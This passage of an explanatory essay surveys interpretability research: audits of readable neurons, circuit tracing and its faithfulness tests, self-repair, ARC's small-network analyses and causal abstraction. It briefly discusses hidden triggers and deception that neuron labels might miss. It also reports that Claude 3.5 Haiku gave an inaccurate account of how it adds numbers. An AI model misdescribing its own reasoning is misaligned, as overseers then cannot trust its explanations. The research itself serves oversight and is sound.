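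Cammarata also doubts that "What does this neuron detect?" is always the best question. He now thinks of neurons less as representing things and more as control flow, the part of a program that determines which steps run. On this view, a neuron is often a gate that lets some information into part of the network and blocks the rest. It may respond to two kinds of input that look unrelated to a person because the network has to process both in the same way next.

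### Three audits

Cammarata's broader claim is based on counts of the neurons people can understand. Hindustan Times reports two counts for GPT-2 XL, an early OpenAI language model, and thezvi quotes the count for Qwen3-32B, a much newer open model from Alibaba.

| Model and year of audit | Sample | What the auditors counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, 2023 | 307,200 neurons | Neurons that OpenAI's automated method could interpret | 1.7% |
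| GPT-2 XL, 2026 | 500 neurons chosen at random | Neurons with just one main meaning | About 70% |
| Qwen3-32B, 2026 | Neuron poles | Poles with one main job, often with small related offshoots | About 90% |

In Qwen3-32B, another 7% or so of the poles had two related jobs, and Cammarata did not yet understand roughly 2–4% of them. He says he found similar results in models with up to trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3.

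A *pole* is the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation. In many modern models, activations can take either sign, and the two signs have opposite effects on later layers. Suppose a neuron becomes strongly positive on past-tense verbs and strongly negative on prices. The neuron has two jobs, but each pole has only one, so a researcher who counts jobs per pole would give it a perfect score.

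If 90% of poles pass the test, then 80–90% of neurons have two readable poles, depending on whether the failing poles belong to the same neurons. The figure doesn't show how many of these neurons do the same kind of job at both poles, so it doesn't mean that 90% of neurons have one job.

The 1.7% and 90% figures are also hard to compare because they come from different models, and Cammarata thinks that bigger models have narrower neurons that are easier to recognise. The two GPT-2 XL audits covered the same network, and its weights did not change between 2023 and 2026, so the whole increase from 1.7% to 70% must come from better tools, more careful thought or a more lenient standard. Chance can't explain it, because a random sample of 500 would usually give a result within about four percentage points of the true share.

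In 2023, GPT-4 wrote a short description of each neuron, and a language model then tried to predict the neuron's activations on new text from that description alone. This standard was demanding because a neuron could fail if it had no coherent meaning, if GPT-4 described it badly, or if the second model made poor predictions from a good description. The 1.7% therefore reflected the method as much as the network. In 2026 Cammarata was asking whether a neuron had one main meaning, which it can have even if nobody can write a description that predicts every activation, so the change from 2023 was not, as thezvi puts it, an "apples-to-apples jump".

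### What counts as one job

Whether the "iy" neuron counts as understood depends heavily on the standard. In a hypothetical sample of 100 passages that activate it, seventy contain "iy" in a word such as "Riyadh" or "Miyazaki", twenty contain "diy", and ten contain only the phrase "do it yourself". Anyone auditing a neuron has to deal with cases like this.

- An auditor who labels the neuron "the letters iy" can explain 90 of the passages, because "diy" contains those letters. The neuron passes if a label has to cover 85% of cases and fails if it has to cover 95%.
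- An auditor who accepts a main job with related offshoots can explain all 100, so the neuron has one job.
- An auditor who separates spelling from meaning finds two jobs. Seventy passages share only a pair of letters, while thirty are about doing things yourself.

The neuron's behaviour is the same in all three cases. HeadTopics notes that the Qwen figures depend on the chosen thresholds, so other researchers would need those thresholds to interpret the 90%.

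The result also depends on how strongly a neuron has to respond before the auditor counts the response. Suppose "do it yourself" activates the "iy" neuron only weakly. An auditor who looks at only the twenty strongest responses will miss the phrase and conclude that the neuron is clean. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng found that a neuron's highest activations accounted for only a very small percentage of its causal effect, and that the inputs that activated it more weakly were often very different from those that activated it most. They propose describing a neuron as a weighted combination of concepts instead of giving it one label.

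Their finding complicates Cammarata's central claim, which, in thezvi's summary, allows for some other use of low activations. If most of a neuron's influence comes from weak responses, "one main job" could accurately describe what makes the neuron respond most strongly but be a poor guide to what it does for the network. The finding doesn't refute him, because closer study might show that the weaker responses are related to that job. An audit would be more convincing if it sampled the whole range of activations. Auditors could also apply the same test to random combinations of neurons to see how often they report "one main job" where there probably isn't one.

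### Objections and replies

An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" thought the essay might become "a major moment in scientific history", and Dean Ball, also of OpenAI, compared it to the biggest days in deep learning. An observer quoted by thezvi joked that half of his feed was people at OpenAI who don't work on interpretability celebrating the essay, while interpretability researchers, including Leo Gao, were calling it "fine". Thezvi thinks the essay is a solid contribution that its admirers have oversold.

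IBTimes UK reports that Neel Nanda called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thinks Cammarata defines a neuron with a single meaning too loosely, and that several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic. The "iy" neuron illustrates this criticism. If "iy" and "do it yourself" count as one job because one grew out of the other, the neuron is monosemantic, but a person who wants to know why it is active still has to choose between two answers.

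The essay partly answers this in a passage thezvi quotes. Cammarata recommends counting a neuron with two or three related meanings as a single unit, and he thinks this grouping is probably harmless to the network because it uses the meanings in similar ways. He also calls polysemanticity "more a claim about the observer than the neuron", since it often means only that nobody has found a good explanation yet. So he and Nanda may agree about what many neurons respond to but disagree about whether to call it one thing. The disagreement still matters in practice because, although related meanings are easier to learn and remember than arbitrary ones, a safety researcher who sees the neuron activate needs to know which meaning applies.

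According to Hindustan Times, Nanda also doubts that anyone could guarantee a complete picture of what a neuron does. In his deliberately absurd example, a neuron that detects pointed objects might be part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with one for socks. Accurate labels for individual neurons needn't reveal what a combination of them does. HeadTopics reports a related objection, that researchers also have to explain how neurons connect into circuits.

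Cammarata responds to worries about completeness by arguing that understanding accumulates. He compares a network to a crossword, in which each answer limits the possibilities for its neighbours. As researchers label more neurons, a wrong label should become easier to notice because it won't fit the labels of connected neurons. He suggests that understanding a whole network may be easier than understanding only the parts that people care about most. He calls his largest hopes highly speculative, and the audits don't test them, because the auditors judged neurons without checking whether their labels fit together.

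Neuron labels also don't cover every part of a transformer. Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, already considers MLP layers fairly tractable, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*. But he expects researchers to need other tools for attention and for the residual stream, the running vector at each position that every layer reads from and adds to. The induction heads that complete "Mr D" are part of attention, and Elhage and colleagues found them in models without ordinary neurons.

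Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis and the language-model audit as preliminary. He promised a companion paper with the technical details, but it had not appeared when IBTimes UK described the dispute. The reinterpretation of the cat and car neuron is better supported than the audits because its evidence includes images that other researchers can easily check. Arora and colleagues provide some independent support for the general approach, but they did not test whether most neurons have one main job.

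### Whether readable neurons would settle the dispute

If Cammarata is right, researchers could inspect neurons directly instead of first training a second network to separate their features. This would remove one of the best reasons to think working up from the smallest parts is hopeless. Detailed study would also take much less work, especially if AI agents can do most of the labelling, as he expects. Researchers who now settle for a steering vector might get a more precise answer with little extra effort. He thinks deceptive behaviour is probably built from parts with a fine structure that people won't discover without looking, so he would rather map a network first and then measure deception than search for a single "deception" direction.

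None of this would make detailed mechanistic understanding necessary. The two-prompt vector that changed Claude Sonnet 4.5's behaviour would still work if every neuron had a clear label. Researchers might even have less reason to study the details themselves, since most could rely on labels that agents had produced.

Readable neurons would not be enough for safety either. A model with a million neurons has two million poles, so the 2–4% that Cammarata does not yet understand would be 40,000–80,000 poles. A hidden trigger might depend on only a few of these, or on an unusual combination of neurons that all have accurate labels.

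If he is wrong and superposition is common, the neuron is usually the wrong unit of analysis. People who want mechanistic understanding would have to keep looking for better units, as they have with sparse autoencoders, and accept the extra step and the errors it adds. That would strengthen the practical case for starting with large-scale patterns, but it wouldn't show that researchers can do without mechanistic understanding, and neither does the field's poor record.

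He could also be right about most neurons' strongest responses but wrong about how much their weaker responses matter. Researchers could then use his labels to form hypotheses about what a model is doing and test them by changing the neurons' activations, but the labels would be a poor basis for claiming that the model will never do something else.

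## Do circuit explanations add up to an account of a whole model?

Even if people could interpret every neuron, they would still have to work out how the neurons together produce behaviour. Circuit researchers try to do this one behaviour at a time. Their results add up to an account of a whole model only if each circuit is accurate and the circuits fit together.

### How researchers find and test a circuit

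Researchers first pick a narrow behaviour. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 small, which has 144 attention heads, completes sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other. After "Mary and John were at the shop, and John handed a drink to", for example, the model should predict "Mary".

A language model gives every candidate for the next token a raw score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. Wang and colleagues subtracted the logit of the wrong name from that of the right one. The difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time. A logit difference of 3.56 makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

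The researchers then worked backwards from the output. They ran the model on a normal sentence but replaced one head's direct contribution to the output with its contribution on a sentence containing three random names. If the logit difference fell sharply, the head mattered. They next looked for earlier heads that influenced those heads, and so on back towards the input.

To test the resulting circuit, researchers ablate everything outside it and measure how much of the behaviour remains. A simple *faithfulness* score is the circuit's logit difference divided by the whole model's. The score depends heavily on what researchers replace the ablated activations with.

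Suppose the logit difference is x + y, where x comes from the proposed circuit and y comes from a head outside it that responds when a name occurs twice. On every test sentence, x and y are both 2, so the whole model's logit difference is 4. On sentences with three different names, y averages 1.

| Replacement for y | Logit difference | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Its average on the test sentences (2) | 4 | 100% |
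| Its average on sentences with three different names (1) | 3 | 75% |
| Zero | 2 | 50% |

Replacing the head's output with its average over the test sentences removes too little. A name occurs twice in every test sentence, so the average preserves exactly the information that the head supplies. Replacing the output with zero can remove too much, because later parts of the network may rely on the head's usual output even when it carries no information about the answer. Wang and colleagues found that zeros gave noisy results, and used the average over sentences with three different names.

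Researchers can also replace an activation with its value on a paired prompt that has a different answer. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) explain how this can hide part of a circuit. In one of their tasks, the model had to track whether a variable in a program held a set or a string. Both prompts in a pair used the same variable name, so swapping activations between them would leave the name unchanged and miss the part of the circuit that copies it.

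A high faithfulness score is not enough. Wang and colleagues also wanted a circuit to contain every part the model uses for the task and no irrelevant ones.

### Three generations of circuits

Wang and colleagues explained GPT-2 small's behaviour with 26 attention heads. Some detect that "John" has already occurred. Others use this to keep the last group, the *name movers*, from attending to "John", so the name movers attend to "Mary" and copy that name to the output. The researchers checked the copying separately by calculating what each name mover would output if it attended fully to a given name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

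This was an impressive result in 2022, but the circuit failed the hardest of the researchers' own tests. It also left out the MLP layers, which contain the model's neurons. The model still did the task well when the researchers ablated any one of these layers except the first. It could no longer do so when they ablated all the later MLP layers together, so testing the layers one at a time had understated their importance.

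In 2025, Anthropic researchers traced circuits in much larger models. They used transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but learn to reproduce a layer's output from its input through a few features. For each prompt, they drew an *attribution graph* showing how strongly the active features influence one another and the answer. For a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, a graph might connect a feature for Dallas to one for Texas, and both to the answer "Austin".

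Gao and colleagues, who were developing a rival method at OpenAI, credit these graphs with producing circuits for a variety of behaviours in commercial models. But they point out that the graphs don't fully explain why attention heads attend where they do. The general connections between features are also noisy, so researchers have to calculate a separate graph for each prompt to get a clean circuit. Each graph explains the model's answer to one prompt, and researchers would still have to work out what the graphs have in common.

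Gao and colleagues instead changed the network, training small transformers on Python code and setting all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They wrote 20 simple tasks and searched for the smallest circuit that could do each one to a fixed standard. On average, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

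One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The whole circuit has 12 nodes, such as neurons and attention channels, and 9 connections. One neuron responds to both kinds of opening mark, and another has a positive output for a double mark and a negative output for a single one. An attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and copies the second's to the end of the string, where it determines the closing mark.

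Another circuit determines whether a list in the code needs one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal for open brackets over all the tokens so far, and an average above a threshold indicates a nested list. Suppose each open bracket counts as 1 and the threshold is 0.15. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, so the model closes both. Among 20 tokens they give only 0.1, so the model wrongly closes just one. The researchers predicted this error from the circuit and confirmed that long nested lists cause it. Ordinary models of similar ability also made this kind of error.

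Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of comparable ability. Making a model of a given size sparser makes its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights has smaller circuits and makes better predictions, but the researchers had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They think weight-sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models.

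The researchers also tried to use sparse models to study ordinary ones. They trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary four-layer model, with *bridges* that translate activations between the two. They then changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and used a bridge to apply the change to the ordinary model, which became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar edit to the signal for whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect. These results are encouraging but preliminary, since they cover two edits to one small model.

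### From one circuit to the whole network

Gao and colleagues chose three circuits because they looked simple, then interpreted each by hand in about a day. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, a 2026 follow-up, found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse models can be explained one at a time, which was not true of ordinary models.

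But the parts of a circuit usually do other things too. The four main components of the string circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses only 9. The main channels of the bracket circuit have 283 connections. So someone who understands how the model closes strings may know little about what the same components do in the rest of a program.

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) tested how closely circuits correspond to tasks. They studied five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters on six tasks, including addition, the task with Mary and John, and school science questions. For each task, they used 1,000 examples to find circuits and another 200 to measure the effects of ablation.

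For every example, they estimated how much each part of the model contributed to the answer and kept the top 10% of parts. The circuit for the whole task consisted of the parts they kept for at least half of the examples. They then measured two properties.

- *Consistency* is the share of an individual example's circuit that also belongs to the circuit for the task.
- *Specificity* is the damage to a task from ablating its own circuit, minus the average damage from ablating the circuits for the other five tasks.

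If ablating the circuit for addition lowered accuracy on addition by 60 percentage points, and ablating the other circuits lowered it by an average of 55 points, the specificity gap would be 5 points. Li and Subramani did the whole analysis twice, once with large components and once with single neurons.

| Parts | Number in each model | Median consistency | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and whole MLP layers | 234–1,188 | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
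| Neurons in MLP layers | 229,376–350,208 | 3.9% | 29.4 points |

Circuits made of large components were consistent across examples, but ablating one damaged other tasks about as much as its own. Circuits made of neurons were much more specific to their task, but hardly any of the neurons recurred from one example to the next. In a smaller test on one model, circuits made of sparse-autoencoder features behaved much like those made of neurons.

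The lack of specificity is not very surprising, since an MLP layer contains thousands of neurons and any task may need some of them. In one model, 17 components belonged to the circuits for all six tasks, and 14 of these were MLP layers. Li and Subramani suggest that such components are general-purpose. If so, they belong in an account of the whole model, but they don't explain how the model handles addition differently from a science question.

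For some tasks, the neuron circuits may also have low consistency because the questions require different knowledge. We should expect a model to use different neurons for a question about magnets than for one about volcanoes. But then the model may have no single "circuit for science questions", and the researchers would need to find many smaller circuits or describe what the different sets of neurons have in common.

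Li and Subramani found exceptions in both directions. When they ablated only the large components in the addition circuit but not in another task's circuit, the model lost 95% of its accuracy on addition and 25% on other tasks. Ablating the neuron circuit for the task with Mary and John had no effect on that task. Some circuits evidently match their tasks better than others, so researchers have to check each one.

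### When other parts compensate

Researchers can't reliably build an account of a whole model by ablating each part and recording the effect, because of self-repair, in which other parts compensate for the ablated one. For example, Wang and colleagues found *backup name movers*, which normally don't copy the right name to the output but start to when researchers ablate the regular name movers.

Suppose a regular name mover adds 2 to the logit difference and its backup adds nothing. If a researcher ablates the regular head, the backup starts to add 1.5, so the logit difference falls by only 0.5. If she ablates only the backup, the logit difference doesn't change. She might add these two effects and conclude that the heads together contribute 0.5, but ablating both would lower the logit difference by 2.

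Researchers can ablate several heads together to detect whether other heads take over when some are removed, but the number of combinations grows quickly. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads and 487,344 groups of three. Researchers can also measure a head's direct contribution to the output while preventing later heads from reacting, as Wang and colleagues did when they searched for name movers. That method shows what the regular heads normally do, but not which other heads would take over without them.

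Researchers who want to remove an ability from a model need to know about self-repair, because the model may keep the ability after losing the parts that normally provide it. An explanation of how the model usually picks a name can leave the backup parts out.

### What learned features leave out

Circuits made of learned features have a further problem, which is that the autoencoders or transcoders that supply the features reconstruct activations imperfectly. The full activation is h = ĥ + e, where ĥ is the part the features account for and e is the remainder.

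Researchers who test such a circuit have to decide what to do with the remainder, e. Suppose the circuit's features contribute 3 to a logit difference of 4, and e contributes 1. If the researchers leave e in place, the circuit appears to account for the whole behaviour, even though a quarter of it is unexplained. If they remove e, the score falls to 75%, but later layers receive activations that the original model would not have produced. Errors from one layer can then affect the next, so small errors in each layer can produce a large error in the answer.

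Gao and colleagues warn that circuits of this kind may partly reflect the features researchers chose rather than the model's own mechanisms. Their sparse models avoid this problem because the nodes in a circuit are the network's own neurons and channels. But the bridges from these models to ordinary ones reintroduce it, because each bridge is a kind of sparse autoencoder.

Even in the sparse models, the explanations are not exact. Some nodes still have several meanings, especially in circuits for harder tasks, and some carry information in how active they are, not just in whether they are active. The researchers tested each circuit by replacing every activation outside it with that activation's average over the training data. In early experiments with a stricter test, which replaces those activations with values taken at random from the data, they got worse results. Averaging removes most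 of the variation that might disturb a circuit, so a circuit can pass the first test and still fail the stricter one.

### Several circuits for the same behaviour

More than one circuit may pass the same test. If a network computes an answer along two separate paths, either path might preserve the behaviour when researchers ablate the other. Two teams could then publish different circuits with equally good scores.

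Li and Subramani found that two standard methods for estimating which parts matter gave very different results. On a scale from 0 (no shared parts) to 1 (identical circuits), the two methods' circuits for the same task scored only 0.23 when made of large components. Circuits that a single method found for two different tasks scored 0.56. A researcher who looked only at the lists of parts might learn more about the method than about the task. However, both methods agreed on the broader contrast between large components and neurons.

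Even researchers who agree on the parts of a circuit may disagree about what those parts compute. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) cites a proof that one algorithm can fit several circuits and one circuit can fit several algorithms.

Different models may also have different circuits for the same task. Sun and Toneva report that earlier studies found one circuit for the Mary and John task in two sizes of GPT-2, and another in Pythia, a family of open models from a different developer. Both accounts could still be correct, but the difference limits how far researchers can generalise from one model to another.

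Sun and Toneva developed a way to check whether two models use the same algorithm without first describing that algorithm. They make variants of each model by altering parts outside its circuit, which should leave the algorithm unchanged. They then test whether each model's activations resemble those of its own variants more than those of the other model. If they find no difference, the models score close to 1. Scores on the Mary and John task averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two model families, but 0.13 between them.

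If this method is reliable, researchers could study a small Pythia model and apply the result to one almost twenty times larger. That would make a complete account of a large model less daunting, though it would help only with behaviours the small model shares. The method also requires researchers to know which parts of the model are outside the circuit, so mistakes in finding circuits could affect its results.

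### What full understanding would require

Nobody has a complete account of a large language model to compare these partial explanations with. ARC uses its AlgZoo collection to study what a complete account of a very small network would look like. It wants to calculate the network's accuracy from the weights instead of testing the network on examples, an approach it also pursues in its work on rare catastrophes.

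The simplest network that ARC describes in detail has 10 parameters. It reads two numbers and has to output the position of the second-largest, which is the smaller of the two. ARC analyzed the trained network and was then able to write a perfect version by hand. This version has two neurons, a and b, and reads the numbers p and q one after the other.

1. After reading p, it sets a = max(0, p) and b = max(0, −p).
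2. After reading q, it replaces a with max(0, q − a + b) and b with max(0, a − b − q). Since a − b was equal to p, the new values are max(0, q − p) and max(0, p − q).
3. It gives the first position a score of a − b and the second a score of b − a, and chooses the higher.

For the numbers 3 and 5, the neurons' values are first 3 and 0, then 2 and 0. The scores are 2 and −2, so the network correctly chooses the first position.

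The trained network is slightly worse because some of its weights don't balance exactly. ARC calculated from the weights that the network should make about one mistake in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. Estimating the rate by testing would have required tens of thousands of examples.

To claim full understanding of a network, ARC requires an accurate calculation and also counts how many surprising facts the explanation relies on, measured in bits. Without that count, a person could "explain" a network by listing what it does in every possible case. Checking whether a weight is positive or negative adds one bit, because it could have been either. The explanation of the 10-parameter network uses about 40 bits, and ARC thinks training plausibly had to put about that much information into the weights. An explanation that needs many more bits leaves out some regularity. The number of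 separate cases grows exponentially with depth, so in a deeper network a list of them would soon contain more information than the weights.

ARC's account of the 32-parameter network is less certain. The network finds the second-largest of three numbers with 98.5% accuracy. ARC had to use approximate symmetries among the weights to shorten the explanation, and could then estimate the network's accuracy about as efficiently as by testing random examples.

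The 432-parameter network has 16 neurons and finds the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy. ARC understands several of its neurons well. One holds approximately the largest number seen before the latest one, and another holds the amount by which the latest number exceeds it. For example, after the network reads 3, 7, 5 and 9, their values are about 7 and 2. Three others combine such values to compute what the largest number would be if one of the inputs were missing.

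ARC extended this idea into a handmade network with 22 neurons that is 99% accurate. ARC therefore knows what five of the trained network's neurons do and has an algorithm that solves the task. But the other 11 neurons are mostly more densely connected, and ARC can't match most of them to neurons in its handmade network. It also can't say how the small errors in its descriptions combine, so it can't derive the trained network's 95.3% accuracy from the weights as efficiently as someone could estimate it by testing. ARC says a method that could do this for most of its larger networks would be a major breakthrough.

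This is strong evidence that accurate labels for some parts of a network, even combined with a plausible algorithm, can fail to explain the whole. It is weaker evidence about how hard larger networks are to understand, because a network with only 16 neurons may have to use each one for several purposes, while a larger network has more room to keep its computations separate. Gao and colleagues found that larger sparse models have smaller circuits, which suggests that size can sometimes make a network easier to understand.

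ARC's standard is also higher than many purposes require. Gao and colleagues predicted that long lists would confuse their model, though they could not derive its overall accuracy or explain most of its other behaviour. Some good predictions about a network therefore do not require a complete account of it, but a guarantee that a model will never do something may require one.

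## When is a high-level description true of a network?

A high-level description of a network can be true even if it leaves out almost every detail, just as "this program sorts a list" can be true of a program with a million lines. But it can also match every answer the network gives and be wrong about how the network produces them. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) call such descriptions "just-so" stories in *Causal Abstraction*. It is difficult to find a description that is both true and much simpler than the full list of weights.

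### Swapping values between two inputs

Under *causal abstraction*, a high-level algorithm describes a network if researchers can match each variable in the algorithm to its own part of the network, so that changing the variable has the same effect as changing the matching part. The parts must not overlap, and some of the network may not correspond to any variable.

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of a network that adds three digits, a, b and c. A person might add a and b first, then add c. To find out whether the network does the same, researchers look for a set of neurons, L, that holds the intermediate sum S = a + b. They test each candidate with an *interchange intervention*, which copies activations from one run of the network into another.

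1. Choose a base input, such as (1, 2, 3), and a source input, such as (4, 5, 6).
2. Work out the algorithm's answer for the base input if S had its value from the source input. S is then 4 + 5 = 9 instead of 1 + 2 = 3, so the answer is 9 + 3 = 12.
3. Run the network on the source input and record the activations at L.
4. Run the network on the base input, but replace the activations at L with the recorded ones and let the calculation continue.

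The intervention succeeds if the network's output is 12. In symbols, the hypothesis about S is true if

A(x; S ← x′) = N(x; L ← x′)

for every base input x and source input x′, where A is the algorithm and N is the network. The share of pairs for which the two sides agree is the *interchange intervention accuracy*.

A single success proves little, because other networks could pass the same test. The table shows the output for the base input (1, 2, 3) with two source inputs, depending on what L holds.

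| What L holds | Output with source (4, 5, 6) | Output with source (4, 5, 7) |
|---|---|---|
| a + b | 12 | 12 |
| b + c | 12 | 13 |
| a | 9 | 9 |
| a + b + c | 15 | 16 |

The hypothesis predicts 12 in both columns. A network that adds b and c first passes with the source (4, 5, 6), because 1 + (5 + 6) is also 12, but fails with (4, 5, 7), because 1 + (5 + 7) is 13. The (4, 5, 6) test can't distinguish the two networks because a and c both rise by 3. If researchers chose the digits at random, a and c would change by the same amount in only 6.7% of pairs, so the wrong network would fail most of the tests.

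Geiger and colleagues also tried the method on a version of BERT that they had trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They tested whether the model computes the relation between the noun phrases in the two sentences before it compares the whole sentences. Probes detected this relation at nearly every location examined, but interchange interventions supported the hypothesis at only a few, so the information was present in many places where the model didn't seem to use it. Even at the best location, the hypothesized algorithm matched the network on only some of the test examples.

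### Swapping along a direction

If networks spread features over many neurons, researchers who swap whole neurons may disturb several features at once. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced distributed alignment search, which uses training to find directions that match the algorithm's variables. For one direction v of length one, a base activation h and a source activation s, the swap is

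h′ = h + v(v · s − v · h)

Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents a + b along the direction v = (0.6, 0.8). The base activation is (5, 0), whose component along v is 3, and the source activation is (7, 6), whose component is 9. The interchange intervention adds 6v to the base activation, giving (8.6, 4.8), which raises the component along v to 9 and leaves the perpendicular component unchanged. Steering vectors also move activations along a direction, but an interchange intervention uses a second input to set the amount, so the algorithm predicts a specific answer.

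The paper found directions that perfectly matched a variable for lexical entailment, the relation between words such as "dog" and "animal". But closer study showed that the representation consisted of smaller parts that encoded which words were present. In the addition example, L might similarly hold a and b as separate numbers. Swapping both would still give 12, but researchers could also swap only the part that holds a, which would give 4 + 2 + 3 = 9. They couldn't do this if L held only the sum. The representation of another variable in the paper, whether two things were equal, did not break down into the identities of those things.

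Real networks rarely match an algorithm perfectly. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers from 1 to 10 without errors. Up to layer 4, they could locate each number separately, and by layer 11 only the total. In between, no order of addition fitted fully. "Add the first two numbers, then the third" fitted best, probably because GPT-2 can use the first number but not the third when it processes the second.

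Pîslar and colleagues ask whether an account that passes 70% of its tests is mostly right or completely misleading. They propose describing the network with different algorithms for different inputs. In one comparison, on a logic task with 64 possible inputs, no single algorithm was perfectly accurate on more than half of the inputs, but a combination was perfectly accurate on 75%. Researchers can always reach 100% by saying that the network computes the answer in one step, but that doesn't explain how the network does it.

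Their method picks the inputs for each algorithm according to which interventions succeeded. Unless someone can say what the inputs for each algorithm have in common, the combined account is partly a list of the cases in which it works.

### How a flexible map can fit any algorithm

Distributed alignment search normally uses linear maps, which rotate the activations and read off some of the new coordinates. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the maps to be linear. In principle, researchers could use any reversible function φ to translate activations into the algorithm's variables, change one variable, and translate the result back.

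*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if φ can be arbitrarily complex, then under fairly mild conditions it can match any algorithm for a task to any network that does the task. Passing the test therefore doesn't distinguish one such algorithm from another. The proof assumes that no layer loses information about the input, that every layer can still lead to any output, that the algorithm's steps can fit into the order of the network's layers, and that the set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text.

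The addition example shows roughly why this happens. There are 1,000 possible inputs of three digits. If a layer has a different activation for each, a flexible enough φ can work like a lookup table. It can identify the input from the activation and compute a + b. After a swap, it can return an activation that makes the rest of the network output 12. The intervention will then succeed even if the network never adds a and b before adding c, because φ has done that addition.

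Sutter and colleagues found such maps in practice. For the Mary and John task, they tested an algorithm that depends on the order in which the names appear against Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. With a non-linear map, interchange intervention accuracy was 100% on randomly initialised models of every size. These models had learned nothing, so the algorithm could hardly be how they did the task.

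In a smaller experiment, Sutter and colleagues used a three-layer network that judges whether two pairs of objects are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or in neither. With linear maps, the algorithm fitted early layers much better than the third, which seemed to show where the network did each step. With non-linear maps, it fitted every layer almost perfectly. But for another algorithm, which copies the first object and does the rest in a single step, the fit stayed at about 50% with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their non-linear map was still too simple to fit it. A suitable map may therefore exist but be hard to find.

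Restricting φ to linear maps makes the test informative again, because a rotation can't act as a lookup table, so the network has to do most of the computation. The largest Pythia model began to learn the task about 3,000 steps into training. The linear map's fit improved roughly in step with the model's performance and was nearly perfect only after full training. A sufficiently complex non-linear map fitted almost perfectly throughout training.

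Researchers who allow only linear maps could miss concepts that networks represent non-linearly, and Sutter and colleagues cite growing evidence that such concepts exist. These researchers could then reject a true account, but allowing complex maps can make any account look true. Sutter and colleagues lean towards linear maps but admit they can't formally justify the preference. Their linear maps sometimes achieved higher accuracy on the task than the model itself, so even these maps may have computed part of the answer.

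Researchers can also test whether the map works on unfamiliar inputs. When Sutter and colleagues trained non-linear maps on sentences with one set of names and tested them on sentences with other names, the maps failed, as a lookup table would. Researchers don't have to decide in advance how the network represents things to run this test, but they do have to choose new inputs that are different enough, since the same maps did well on new sentences with familiar names.

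Researchers who study large-scale patterns with representation engineering already satisfy the linear restriction, because they look for directions. They therefore avoid this problem, but they can still be wrong about what a direction represents.

### Plausible accounts that were wrong

Some mistaken accounts come from the model itself. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers used attribution graphs to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two numbers. When they asked the model how it had done a sum, it described the method taught in schools, adding the last digits and carrying the one. The graphs instead showed two parallel paths, one for the approximate size of the total and one for its last digit. For 36 + 59, knowing that the total is about 92 and ends in 5 is enough to get 95.

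Both accounts give the right answer to ordinary sums, so researchers can't use those sums to distinguish them, but they could use an interchange intervention. Suppose they replaced the model's information about the last digits of 36 + 59 with the corresponding information from 32 + 52. If the model carried digits, the last digits would add up to 4 with nothing to carry, so the answer would be 84. If it used the two paths, its estimate of the total would still be about 92, but the last digit would be 4, so the answer would be 94.

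This distinction matters to someone who plans to use a model's explanations to supervise it, but not to someone who only wants to know whether Haiku can add.

Sparse autoencoders can also produce convincing descriptions of things a network never learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on ordinary Pythia models and on copies with random weights. A language model described each feature in a random sample, then used the description to judge whether the researchers had marked the right words in further passages. In the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, features from the trained and random networks got similar scores.

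The descriptions of the random networks' features could still have been true. Many of these features responded to a single word or part of a word, and a random network can pass that information along without having learned anything. When Heap and colleagues replaced each word in the trained model's input with new random numbers, so that the same word looked different every time, the scores fell almost to chance. The autoencoders had probably found structure that was already in the text.

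Heap and colleagues also found differences that the scores did not capture. Features in later layers of trained networks responded to a wider range of words, as expected if they represented more abstract ideas, while those in random networks mostly remained tied to one or a few words. The smallest trained model also scored noticeably better than its random counterpart. Heap and colleagues cite another team's study of models trained on chess games, in which autoencoders found much more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones. Researchers can therefore detect an empty result by comparing a network with a random copy, without tracing a circuit.

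Interventions can also mislead. In 2023, Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange, Atticus Geiger and Neel Nanda described an illusion that can occur in *activation patching*, the general name for replacing activations with those from another run. Two neurons are enough to reproduce the illusion.

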